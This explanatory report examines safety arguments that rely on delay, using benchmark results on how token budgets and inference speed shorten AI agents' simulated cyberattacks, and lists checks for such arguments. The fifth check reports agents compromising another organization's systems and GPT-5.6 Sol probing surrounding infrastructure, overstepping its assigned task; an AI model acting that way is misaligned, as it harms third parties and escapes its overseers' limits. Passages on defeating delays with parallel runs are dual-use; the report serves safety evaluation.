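AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

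The benefit of a larger token budget varies by type of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. At that rate, if the 20-hour attack uses 5 million tokens, its chance of success is about 12%. If inference is ten times faster, the chance in the same 20 hours rises to between 18% and 30%, depending on how much extra tool time the additional tokens need.

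Faster inference can raise an agent's success rate even when it barely shortens the task. If a task takes 1 hour of generation and 9 hours of environment time, making inference ten times faster would cut the total from 10 hours to 9.1. But the agent could instead use the full hour to generate ten times as many tokens between its tool calls. Better planning might also reduce the number of interactions the task needs (n), which would contradict the premise that faster inference leaves n unchanged.

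These estimates are rough because AISI varied the token budget, not the inference speed. Its budgets also count input tokens, including the history the agent rereads at every step. More steps also usually mean more tool calls.

Extra time seems to help strong models most. In *ExploitGym* (2026), agents had two hours to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The two best models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, ran out of time on 24% and 36% of the tasks. With the limit extended to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Faster inference would probably have let Mythos Preview solve some of those later tasks within two hours, but it would have done little for Opus 4.6.

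### Where delay is most convincing

The argument is strongest when physical processes set the length of each wait and nobody can predict the results. Suppose a harmful project needs ten six-hour experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. The experiments must run one after another, which takes 60 hours. If the authorities will shut the project down after 48 hours, it can't finish in time, even with an infinitely fast model.

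Extra equipment might shorten the project, though. If each result leaves only three plausible designs for the next experiment, a project with four sets of equipment can run the current experiment alongside all three versions of the next one, then keep the relevant version. It completes two stages every six hours and finishes in 30 hours. Anyone relying on experiment delays in a safety argument therefore also has to show that there are too many possible next steps, or too little equipment, for the project to try them in advance.

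Account lockouts give less protection when an attacker can target many accounts. At 20 guesses an hour on one account, an attacker can try 480 of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs in a day, a 4.8% chance of success. But if access to any one of 1,000 such accounts is enough, the attacker can make 20,000 guesses an hour across them and will probably succeed within the first hour.

### Checks for a delay argument

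A developer who wants to rely on delay should make at least these checks:

1. Time representative tasks, including the fastest version of the harm. The simulated networks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* are small and undefended, so attacks on real companies could take longer. But an average over all runs can exaggerate the time an attack needs. In *ExploitGym*, Opus 4.6's runs averaged 67 minutes, while its successful runs averaged 18.

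2. Give the agent the best available tools. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers improve prompts, tools and harnesses until further effort brings little gain. For a delay argument, they should also optimize for speed, with prepared containers, fast builds and an instruction to hurry. The *ExploitGym* agents had no specialized tools for developing attacks, so a well-equipped attacker might need less time.

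3. Remove human approvals. Permission prompts, plan reviews and any other waits that the attacker can remove don't count towards the minimum.

4. Run many instances in parallel. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of finishing by the deadline, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Real attempts often fail for the same reasons, which makes the gain smaller. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed token budget among ten attempts raised success by only about 3 to 6 percentage points on tasks with tools, but an attacker in a hurry can give every attempt a full budget. Mixing models helps as well. Mythos Preview solved 157 *ExploitGym* tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, and between them they solved 186.

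5. Look for other routes to the goal. The *ExploitGym* researchers gave agents a particular flaw to exploit, but 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successful break-ins used a different one. Some agents running the benchmark even compromised another organization's systems. OpenAI later built a test based on this incident, using the benchmark's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A minimum time for the assigned method would have said nothing about that shortcut.

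6. Measure again after every change of model, harness or serving speed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Even a new version of the same model can change the result: an updated Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In simulations by OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per computer-use task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Serving speed can change without any new model. Five weeks after OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it announced Ultrafast mode, whose 14-fold top speed would cut the 20-hour example to 8.9 hours, too fast for a 12-hour response.
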